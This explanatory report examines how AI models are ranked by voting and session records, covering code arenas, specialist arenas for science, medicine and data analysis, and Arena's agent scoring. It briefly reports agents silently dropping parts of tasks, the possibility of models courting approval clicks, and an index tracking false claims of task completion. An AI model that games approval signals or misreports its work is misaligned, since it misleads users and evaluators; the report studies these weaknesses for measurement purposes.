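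Most users test a program only briefly. *BigCodeArena* analysed 5,557 sessions in which users tried out a program's interface, and found that 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. One user, who had asked for an event planner, tested the form with a date, a time, a video link and a placeholder name, then called the design boring and asked for more emoji and brighter colours.

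A quick test can miss errors in the date functions. BigCodeArena runs each program in a fresh environment without the user's file, and it tells the models that no other files exist unless the program creates them. Unless the prompt includes some lines from the file, each model has to make up its own sample dates. If B chooses only formats that it reads correctly, its output will look perfect. The user can paste real lines into the code, including 05/11/2026, but is likely to do so only if they already suspect a problem. For programs in C, C++, Go, Java and Rust, the site tells the models to supply the test cases themselves.

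Suppose everyone runs both functions, but only a quarter of voters try a date that B gets wrong, and the rest vote as the readers did in the earlier example. A still loses narrowly, as it did when only a quarter of voters ran the code.

#### What stays hidden

Voters can miss some faults even when they test both apps carefully. For example, a dentist might ask Code Arena for a booking site and get two apps that both show a calendar, accept an appointment and display a confirmation.

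One of them may let patients see each other's appointments by changing a number in the page's address. The dentist would have to think like an attacker to find this. The app may also fail when two patients book the last free slot at the same time, which one person trying it out is unlikely to discover.

Maintainability is equally hard to see. A website whose code repeats the opening hours in eleven places looks the same as one whose code stores them once. BigCodeArena lets voters comment on maintainability and efficiency separately, but running a program once gives them little basis for judging either.

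A front-end app can also display "Booking confirmed" without saving anything on a server. The full-stack version of Code Arena lets users open the database and check that the appointment was saved. They would still need to read the server code, or test it deliberately, to find out whether it protects patients' records.

### Why web pages favour visual judgement

Voters see a web page's appearance first, and anyone can have an opinion about it. The prompts on WebDev Arena also leave the design largely to the models, since half of them were no longer than 11 tokens, or roughly eight words. If two chess games both have a board and pieces that move, a voter may well choose the one with the better-looking board.

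Checking whether a game follows the rules takes more knowledge. One prompt Arena has published is for a chess game that highlights legal moves and detects checkmate. Someone who knows the fastest possible checkmate, which takes two moves by each side, can test checkmate detection in a few seconds. Others might have to finish a whole game. Few voters will set up the positions needed to check castling or *en passant*, an unusual way of capturing a pawn.

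Appearance matters in web design, where an ugly page that works may still fail its owner. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the relevant skills as whatever helps a model create "an appealing application that functions as the user intended". This description suits front-end work but fits poorly with programming that has no visible result, such as moving a company's records to a new database or writing the software that controls a pump. A model that writes attractive pages may also be good at those tasks, but votes on its pages can't establish that.

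Rankings change even between kinds of web app. In May 2026 Arena sorted more than 250,000 prompts into seven overlapping categories. GPT-5.5 was especially strong in simulations and games, while Meta's Muse Spark did well on marketing sites and consumer apps. The order of the models could change even more for code that runs on a server or a medical device. In June 2026 Arena appropriately described the leaderboard as a ranking for "front-end web development tasks", not for programming in general.

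### How many votes it takes to separate two models

Voters who see programs run can still split almost evenly between two models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, counted a pair of models as a near tie if each won between 40% and 60% of the decisive votes between them. In BigCodeArena, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were near ties, compared with 6 of 34 (17.6%) in Chatbot Arena.

In a near-tie pair, the votes split almost evenly between the two models. This can happen even when every voter has a firm preference, so a near-tie pair may have few battles that end in a tie.

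The number of votes needed to separate two models depends on d, the distance between the better model's true win rate and 50%. After n decisive votes, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The usual test, at the 5% significance level, reports a difference if the measured rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed nine times out of ten, the true rate has to be another 1.28 standard errors away, or 3.24 in total. So

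d = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 2.63/d².

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of votes:

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 14 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

Lee reports that the close pairs in BigCodeArena require a median of about 1,364 decisive votes. The median margin for these pairs was 4.9 percentage points, for which the formula gives only about 1,100 votes, so one of these figures may be slightly off. Either vote count, for a single pair of models, is more than a fifth of all the votes in BigCodeArena's ranking.

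The true requirement is even higher because Lee leaves out ties. In Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 21% among near-tie pairs and 11% among all the pairs Lee examined. Tang and colleagues found a weaker link between ties and evenly matched models.

#### Is code harder to judge than chat?

Lee takes the higher share of near ties in BigCodeArena as a sign that code is still hard to judge even when voters can run it, because their preferences also depend on qualities such as readability and design. This is plausible, but the gap between 41% and 17.6% is weak evidence for it.

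Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten decisive votes but required at least 200 for Chatbot Arena. With ten votes, a model that would win 65% of the time in the long run has an almost even chance of winning between 40% and 60% of them. The models also differed. In the typical Chatbot Arena pair, the better model won 82% of the votes, which suggests many of these pairs were badly mismatched. BigCodeArena compared ten leading models from about the same time. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so Lee's 66 must include additional models or count some pairs more than once.

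Votes on running code can also produce large gaps between models. In WebDev Arena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the second-placed model by 117 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 66%. By Lee's formula, about 100 decisive votes would be enough to detect a gap that large.

#### Votes spread over many models

The average number of votes for each pair of models can fall even as total votes rise. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* had 66,698 votes on 31 models in December 2025, an average of 143 for each possible pair. By June 2026 it had 391,241 votes on 90 models, and the average had fallen to 98.

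The rating formula partly makes up for this by using results against shared opponents, but it could not separate the models in second to fifth place in December, whose ratings ranged from 1465 to 1485. If two of those models really were 20 points apart, it would take about 3,200 decisive votes between them to show it reliably.

Lee warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. It may only mean that too few people voted.

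### When few voters are qualified

Specialised fields have fewer people who can judge the answers. Suppose 100 engineers who write software for medical devices each cast ten decisive votes, spread evenly over ten models. Each of the 45 pairs of models would get about 22 votes, which is enough to detect a difference reliably only if the better model wins about 85% of the time.

Separating one close pair of models would take the engineers far more time. If a quarter of their votes were undecided, as on WebDev Arena, they would have to judge about 1,850 battles to produce 1,364 decisive votes. At ten minutes per battle, the limit BigCodeArena set for its two experts, that is more than 300 hours of work.

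Including votes from people who haven't tested the code may not help. In the date function example, 30% of voters tested the code, and 90% of those testers chose A. About 16 testers voting alone would be enough to show that A was ahead. With the other voters included, A's win rate was 51.5%, and it would take about 11,700 votes to show that A was ahead. About 3,500 of those would come from testers, more than 200 times as many as if only testers voted.

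A site could instead try to choose prompts on which the models differ more. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing up the votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. Concentrating the votes helps only when a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference, and a site has to use some votes to find out which kinds those are.

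A small, carefully chosen set of questions might also make each vote more informative. Lee found that preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench's fixed questions than in Chatbot Arena, and that the same number of votes usually gave a clearer result. But 3 of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near ties, and the typical close pair needed almost 1,900 decisive votes on MT-Bench, compared with about 500 in Chatbot Arena.

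## Votes by specialists in science, medicine and data analysis

Some voting sites cover a single field and recruit voters who work in it. SciArena does this for questions about scientific papers, and MedArena does it for medical questions. DSArena covers data analysis but does not check what its voters know. All three use Chatbot Arena's side-by-side format.

### Who votes, and on what

On SciArena, a researcher might ask about the difficulties of studying large RNA molecules for use in drugs. The site searches a library of papers and gives the same 30 results to two models, which each write an answer with citations. It also strips out bold text and other formatting. *SciArena* first recruited 102 PhD and other graduate students, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour's training before voting. The site is also open to the public.

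MedArena admits only clinicians. American users sign in through Doximity, a professional network that has confirmed their licences, or enter a provider number that the site looks up (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *MedArena*, 2026). Clinicians elsewhere must supply credentials, which nobody verifies. Of the 357 people who had voted by November 2025, 62% had at least five years' licensed experience.

DSArena's users upload a data set with a question, and two models then run code, draw charts and write complete reports. Sun and colleagues do not report the occupations of their 779 users, so the results are evidence about specialist work more than about how specialists vote.

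| Site | Voters | Options | Votes | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 102 recruited researchers, plus the public | A, B, tie, both bad | 20,832 | 82% |
| MedArena | 357 clinicians | A, B, tie, neither | 1,571 | Not reported |
| DSArena | 779 users of unknown expertise | A or B | 2,038 | Not reported |

SciArena's voters picked a winner more often than Chatbot Arena's. In SciArena, 8% of votes were ties and 3% were "both bad", compared with 19% and 17% in Chatbot Arena's public log. Specialists may find it easier to tell answers apart, but SciArena also used newer models and gave them relevant papers.

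### Errors a specialist can see while reading

The agreement between SciArena's researchers is good evidence for pairwise voting. In 400 battles, a second researcher with a closely related background judged the same two answers and cast the same vote as the first 82% of the time. Two people voting at random, choosing each option as often as it appears in the full data, would match about 40% of the time. Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. The site's battles involve hundreds of different pairs of models, so the researchers could hardly have agreed this often by favouring one strong model, as could have happened in Arena's 160-battle validation.

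Three of the organisers also reviewed 150 votes from the public. They could not assess 17 because they did not know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. This is a weaker test than asking for a second vote, because a reviewer who already knows which answer won may accept any plausible choice.

Comments on MedArena show that clinicians can spot errors that most lay voters could not. In one battle, two models described a microscope image, and a clinician noted that one had correctly identified a protein tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease while the other had invented a balloon-shaped structure. In another battle, a model mistook brain tissue for liver.

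SciArena's organisers found similar faults when they studied 100 battles in which both answers were poor or a leading model had lost. Some answers avoided the question, confused technical terms or left out the mechanism the researcher asked about. A specialist can notice these faults while reading. Other answers misreported the papers they cited, which is harder to notice without opening those papers.

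Even specialists may not read answers in full. The typical clinician on MedArena took 55 seconds to judge two answers, although a tenth took more than five and a half minutes. The median winning answer had 4,386 characters and the median losing answer had 3,804. Together that is about 1,300 words, which take about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Many clinicians must therefore have skimmed, even if some started reading while the answers were still appearing.

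### How the rankings differ from the general one

Comparisons with Arena's general ranking are rough, because the sites tested different models at different times. The sites also have only about 20 to 30 votes for each possible pair of models, so small rating gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena's general ranking in July 2025. In January 2026 it was eighth on SciArena, where specialists vote, 90 points behind OpenAI's o3. Five of the seven models above it were newer, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus were not. In other cases the specialists agreed with the public. The downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had ranked only 32nd on LMArena, came 37th of 38 on SciArena.

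MedArena's clinicians rated GPT-4o 122 points above o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 238 points behind GPT-4o, which means it would be expected to lose about four out of five battles between them. It had done much better on Chatbot Arena in 2024, when it shared sixth place among a larger group of models.

Special

ist rankings can also differ. On DSArena, Claude Opus 4.8 was 301 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues had rated the two almost equally accurate and found Gemini more useful. Medical questions and data reports require different skills, but DSArena also ran Gemini at a low reasoning setting, which may have affected its ranking.

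Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the task more directly in *Search Arena*. Search Arena was a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. In ordinary chat, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search and one that could not were almost level, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On Search Arena, the version without search lost to models that could search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. The opponents differed between the two tests, but the result suggests that a model's rank depends partly on what people come to the site to ask.

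### Specialists with different priorities

Clinicians on MedArena could explain their votes, and 153 of the 1,571 votes came with a reason. About a third of the reasons praised depth and detail, a fifth mentioned accuracy and a tenth mentioned references or current guidelines. Accuracy may have come up less often because both answers were usually accurate. The reasons varied with the task. Presentation made up 60% of those given for patient materials, and detail made up 75% of those for clinical paperwork. One clinician rejected an answer as "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief one, although many colleagues favoured longer answers.

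Formatting influenced the clinicians too. Wu and colleagues applied a form of style control and got a coefficient of 0.63 for bold text, compared with 0.02 in Chatbot Arena's analysis. If two models are equally strong, the one with one extra unit of bold text would win 65% of the time. Lists had a coefficient of −0.40, so an answer with more of both would gain much less. Adjusting for style changed the order at the top but left the overall ranking similar.

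On SciArena, researchers who judged the same battle again after at least two weeks repeated their own vote 94% of the time, but agreed with a colleague only 82% of the time. Some may have remembered their first vote, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in what researchers know or value rather than from carelessness.

Written criteria reduce such differences but do not remove them. In HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians mark whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as one on when to refer an emergency. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If they had marked at random with the same overall pass rate of 77%, pairs of physicians would have disagreed in about 35%.

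Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they marked, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Most of the variation was specific to the case. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and to split on borderline ones, though part of this pattern arises automatically because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure quality. If the pattern also holds for votes, experts will be least consistent when two strong models give similar answers, which is when their agreement matters most for a leaderboard.

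They found that when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in cases without any uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This favours Arena's format, because clinicians who judge answers to their own questions should face less of this ambiguity than outside graders do.

### Do voters reward citations that support nothing?

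A voter can count an answer's citations at a glance, but checking them means opening each page and finding the relevant passage. Search Arena can be used to test whether voters reward the citations or the evidence behind them. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, it collected 12,652 votes from the public on 13 models. Its users came from 136 countries, and the site did not ask about their expertise.

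Miroyan and colleagues added the number of citations to the rating formula, much as style control adds headings and length. The citation coefficient was 0.209, so one extra unit of citations counted about as much as a 36-point lead in rating.

They then selected about 800 conversations, spread over eight kinds of request, and downloaded the cited pages. A language model divided each answer into claims and compared each claim with the page cited for it. It labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the citations of each kind and estimated how strongly each count affected the vote. SciArena's organisers ran a similar analysis on 3,000 of their own votes but combined irrelevant and contradicting citations:

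| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | Included above |

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. The effect was equal to a lead of about 47 points for irrelevant citations and about 50 for supporting ones. An irrelevant citation doesn't give voters the evidence they wanted for a claim, though the claim may still be true, since the model may have drawn a reasonable inference or linked to the wrong page.

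These figures are correlations, so voters may have preferred answers with more irrelevant citations because those answers also covered more ground. The sample leaves out conversations whose cited pages the researchers could not download. In a small check on the voters, three experts judged 100 battles and agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

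A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that citations can persuade people who do not check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. They assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

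In one experiment, people trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links increased trust further. Five citations increased trust no more than one did, so the experiment does not explain why the number of citations mattered on Search Arena. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). Checking could mean just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants may have read a source for even fewer answers.

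The researchers who voted on SciArena appear to have been more discerning, since irrelevant or contradicting citations counted against an answer. They may have recognised papers from their own field by author and year. However, SciArena also differed from the other site in that its models cited only academic papers from a shared list of search results, and its organisers used a different language model to label the citations.

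Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 decisive votes from SciArena. After adjusting for the length and content of the answers and for how evenly the citations were spread over different sources, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its opponent was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A similar increase in the variety of sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win. SciArena's own analysis had found a small advantage for extra citations, so neither analysis shows a strong preference for answers with many citations.

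In a second data set, ResearchQA, 31 PhD-level annotators had judged answers to research questions. Hou and colleagues found that these annotators penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, a fault that a reader can spot without opening a source. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take shortcuts when assessing citations, and suggest giving voters clearer criteria or tools that display the cited passage.

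### Claims that need more than a reading

Checking a data analysis can take even longer than checking a citation. DSArena's reports average 3,189 words, so reading the two being compared takes about 25 minutes before the voter opens any code or data. If a model misread the dates in a file of appointments, its chart of appointments per month could look just as convincing as a correct one.

Sun and colleagues measured nine features of each analysis and estimated their effects together, allowing for differences between the models. An analysis with one standard deviation more figures than its opponent had 1.68 times the odds of winning, equivalent to about 90 rating points. The same difference in running time multiplied the odds by 1.59, and in tables by 1.58, while extra words and pages had no clear independent effect. More charts can make an analysis more useful, so this preference isn't necessarily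 a mistake.

Of the 1,751 votes with reasons, 61% were tagged "More complete", 49% "More accurate" and 32% "Better charts". Claude Opus 5 led the overall ranking by 133 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first when Sun and colleagues used only the votes tagged "More accurate".

To compare people with AI judges, Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. Each model agreed with the human vote about two thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (41%), while each AI judge chose it in between 68% and 78%. In one case, the user preferred a report with stronger charts to one that properly handled people whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended.

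This comparison favours the AI judges, because their own opinions determined which report counted as more correct. The human figure could also be due to chance, because with only 37 pairs its margin of error is about 16 points either way. Still, the figure fits the concern that a polished report can hide a statistical error, at least from voters whose training is unknown.

Even a careful medical expert may be unable to tell, when voting, which answer is better. One question on MedArena asked what a doctor needs to know before deciding when to start blood thinners in a patient who had a stroke three days earlier. A neurologist can reject an answer that ignores the size of the stroke or the risk of bleeding. If both answers are medically reasonable but lead to different starting dates, the neurologist has to judge which plan is better without knowing what will happen to the patient. Even that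 outcome would be weak evidence, because a good decision can still end badly. Comparing the two plans properly would take a trial with many patients.

Research ideas are also hard to judge before they have been tested. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes how 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model, then wrote a short paper on their experiments. After the ideas had been carried out, reviewers' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the language model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. The experts' ideas then scored higher on many of these measures.

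The reviewers scored each idea separately, but voters who compare proposals, such as the experts on Ideation Arena, face the same difficulty.

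## Why Arena scores agents without pairwise votes

An AI agent carries out the work it proposes, so people can judge the result as well as the plan, but that result may take hours to produce. When Arena launched its Agent Arena leaderboard on 4 June 2026, it dropped the side-by-side vote and rated models from records of sessions in which each user worked with one agent.

### The trouble with comparing two agents

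In one week of data that Arena described at the launch, the average session contained about 16 tool calls, such as running a command or saving a file. Coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Some projects were far longer. In one that Arena describes, a user spent 162 turns with an agent on the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the agent made 494 tool calls. In a pairwise battle, that user would have had to follow and correct two such projects at once.

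Once two agents have written different programs, a follow-up message sent to both, such as "the November appointments are in May", may apply to only one of them. Since August 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, users have been able to let an agent change code they keep on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. With two agents, they would end up with two competing sets of changes.

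Reading only the agents' final messages would be quicker, but those messages can be misleading. Arena found that when an opening request had several parts, agents covered all of them in 58% of cases, left one incomplete in 34% and dropped one without saying so in 8%.

Long tasks make votes expensive too. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, the median coding task took Claude Fable 5.2 an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Getting one vote from a battle between the two would typically take an hour and cost about $35.

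In its launch post, Arena gives a more general explanation: agents' tasks are becoming both more varied and more complex, so it wanted an evaluation that "scales along with usage and capability". Arena's help page, updated on 18 November 2026, lists three differences from voting: users work with one agent in a long thread, the records include behaviour as well as stated opinions, and Arena can statistically estimate what each component of an agent contributes.

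People can still vote on agents' work. Factory, a company that makes a coding agent, runs a separate ranking called *Agent Arena*, in which two agents complete the same task on their own and people compare the outputs. Factory's own agent ranked first in December 2025. This design suits results that people can inspect in a few minutes, but it doesn't show how an agent responds to corrections. Arena itself still uses votes for the apps in Code Arena. Since October 2026, it has also counted votes between pairs of images made during agent sessions.

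### From a session to a score

When a user starts a session, Arena randomly picks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. The user does not learn its name, even after giving feedback.

Arena then extracts several signals from the record of the session. As of November 2026 there are four:

| Signal | What Arena looks for |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
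| Praise against complaint | More messages of explicit praise than of explicit complaint |
| Steerability | Replies that need no correction, and corrections that lead to an acceptable fix |
| Bash reliability | Few failed commands that were the agent's own fault |

Bash is a program that runs typed commands. A fifth signal at the launch penalised agents for calling tools that did not exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model. If Y is the outcome of a session and T is the model that Arena picked, the effect of model t is

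effect(t) = E[Y | T = t] − E[Y],

where E means the expected value if every model were equally likely to be picked. Arena does not always pick models equally often, so it gives session i the weight

wᵢ = q(Tᵢ) / pᵢ(Tᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the actual probability of picking that model, and q is the probability under equal chances. The estimate is the weighted average outcome of the model's own sessions minus the weighted average outcome of all sessions:

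estimate(t) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions with model t) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions).

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight. Finally, it averages the effects on the four signals, counting each equally, and calls the result "net improvement".

Suppose Arena sends half of all sessions to model A and a quarter each to B and C. A's sessions get a weight of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and the others get (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3. If users approve 70% of A's tasks, 60% of B's and 50% of C's, the weighted average is 60% and A's effect is +10 percentage points. Without the weights, the average would be 62.5% and A's effect would be only +7.5 points, because half of the sessions in the average would be A's.

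The other invented figures work in the same way:

| Signal | A | B | C | Average | A's effect | B's effect | C's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Praise against complaint | 66% | 72% | 54% | 64% | +2 | +8 | −10 |
| Steerability | 80% | 74% | 71% | 75% | +5 | −1 | −4 |
| Bash reliability | 93% | 96% | 90% | 93% | 0 | +3 | −3 |
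| Net improvement | | | | | +4.25 | +2.5 | −6.75 |

A comes first because all four signals count equally. If praise made up half the score and the other signals a sixth each, B would lead 4.3 to 3.5.

### What random assignment can and cannot do

Chatbot Arena asked users to compare answers instead of scoring them because some users are stricter than others. Randomly assigning models to users is another way to handle this. Strict and generous users are then equally likely to get any given model, so differences in strictness largely cancel out over thousands of sessions, as do differences in the difficulty of users' opening requests.

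In a battle, two models answer the same prompt from the same person, whereas in sessions the prompts and people are similar across models only on average. Scoring sessions therefore tends to require more data, but Arena can also collect more, because users don't have to judge a second answer. The November Coding Index draws on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models, or about 15,400 per model.

Those sessions also show more of what happens when people try to use the work. Programmers in Copilot Arena vote within seconds, usually before running the code, whereas an agent's user may run the program, find a fault, ask for a repair and only then approve the task.

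A signal that scores only the sessions where something went wrong can be biased even when models are assigned at random. Until 30 September 2026, steerability measured how well a model fixed mistakes after users corrected it. Suppose one model needed 20 corrections and made 18 successfully, while another needed four and made two. The first would have scored 90% and the second 50%, even though the second made far fewer mistakes and both left two unfixed. Arena recognised this flaw and now scores every reply it can judge.

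Bash reliability replaced a similar measure on 12 October. The old measure counted how many turns a model took to recover from a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. It also relied on simple rules that sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as errors. An AI judge now decides which failures were the agent's fault. Arena reported that "many models have shifted" as a result, although the models had not changed.

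Task completion still depends on users clicking a button. A model that ends with a cheerful request for approval might collect more clicks without doing better work. Users may also give a good model harder tasks later in the session, which could lower its approval rate. When a response is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model, but it does not explain on its help page which model then gets the credit or blame.

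The results also apply to models inside Arena's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. So far Agent Arena ranks only orchestrators, although its formula could cover other components. In a separate test of 21 coding model and harness combinations, Arena found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

Ranking whole sessions can show which model did better, but not which decision made the difference. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise within sessions instead. In one of their tests, a customer-service agent proposes actions such as cancelling an order, and software decides at random, with even odds, whether to review each proposal before the agent carries it out. Comparing final outcomes with and without review shows where a review helps. They found benefits for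 several kinds of order handling.

### A good score for a faulty program

Suppose the user with the date file asks an agent to write a program that loads the appointments into a calendar. The agent writes it, runs it without errors and reports success. The user sees a full calendar, types "perfect" and clicks "approve". All four signals are favourable, but the appointment for 05/11/2026 is in May instead of November.

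The session record can reflect the mistake if the user returns to the same session and complains, but a user who discovers it in November may never go back. Arena also uses session records for its Alignment Index, which measures failures such as claiming that a task is complete when it isn't, but an agent that misread a date has not lied about its work.

Arena also has to choose the signals and their weights, and equal weights do not give the signals equal influence. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gave Claude Fable 5.2 an overall score of +30.5% for 9–15 November and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of +19.5%. The two scored +74.4% and +40.7% on praise against complaint. With four equally weighted signals, that difference alone would account for about 8 of the 11 points between their overall scores. Fable's praise score had a margin of error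 of almost 13 points.

Users may praise an agent because its results work or because it is pleasant, much as tone can win votes in chat. In the Coding Index, which uses points instead of percentages, Fable led Opus by 107 points overall. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346, ahead of Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. For a reader who cares mainly about finished tasks, the three models are close, even though one is far ahead in the overall index.

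#### Scores that move with the competition

Because Arena compares every model with the average, a strong newcomer lowers the others' scores. In Arena's first agent ranking, which had 18 models, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting led with +10.7%. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed 49 models and gave it +7.7%. Stronger competition probably explains part of the fall, though users' tasks may have changed too.

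If the baseline gives all models equal weight, adding a model shifts every existing score by the same amount. Between the weeks of 9–15 and 16–22 November, at least four new models joined, but Fable 5.2 fell by 3.0 points and Opus 5.5 by only 0.4. Most of Fable's drop must have had another cause, such as new sessions or Arena's revision of its method on 18 November.

A score of +27% in November therefore cannot show how much agents have improved since a score of +12% led the ranking in August. To measure that, Arena would have to keep some old models in use and compare new ones with them.

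### Agent, text and code rankings in the same week

Arena's rankings for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in the next edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), put some of the same models in quite different places:

| Model | Text, by votes | Front-end code, by votes | Agents, by session records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (+27.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1506) | 2nd (1819) | 2nd (+19.1%) |
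| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1513) | 6th (1765) | 3rd (+18.3%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top ten | 5th (1766) | 7th (+13.9%) |

Fable ranked seventh on text but was only 24 points behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would be expected to win about 47% of decisive votes between the two. Its lead of 8 percentage points over Opus in the agent ranking is well outside the margins of error, but it can't be compared directly with the 24-point gap on text because the two rankings use different scales.

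The text and agent rankings may differ for reasons other than text voters missing a weakness that agents' users found. A model can be very good at managing files and repairing its own code but have little or no advantage in answering a single question. The two rankings also draw on different requests and possibly different users. Reasoning settings may matter too, since Opus ran at "high" for text and "max" as an agent, while Fable ran at "max" in both.

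The front-end ranking also comes from votes, yet its first two places match those of the agent ranking. This suggests that the kind of work affects the order more than the change from votes to session records does. The evidence is weak, because only two places match and Fable ran at a slightly different setting in the front-end ranking. The match also doesn't show that both methods are right, since an app that looks finished can win both a vote and an approval.

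To separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the task, Arena could apply pairwise votes and session signals to the same requests. It could copy the opening request and files from some agent sessions, give them to a second agent, and ask other people to vote on the two results. Programmers could then test both programs, including with ambiguous dates like 05/11/2026, to see whether the votes or the session signals more often favoured the program that worked.
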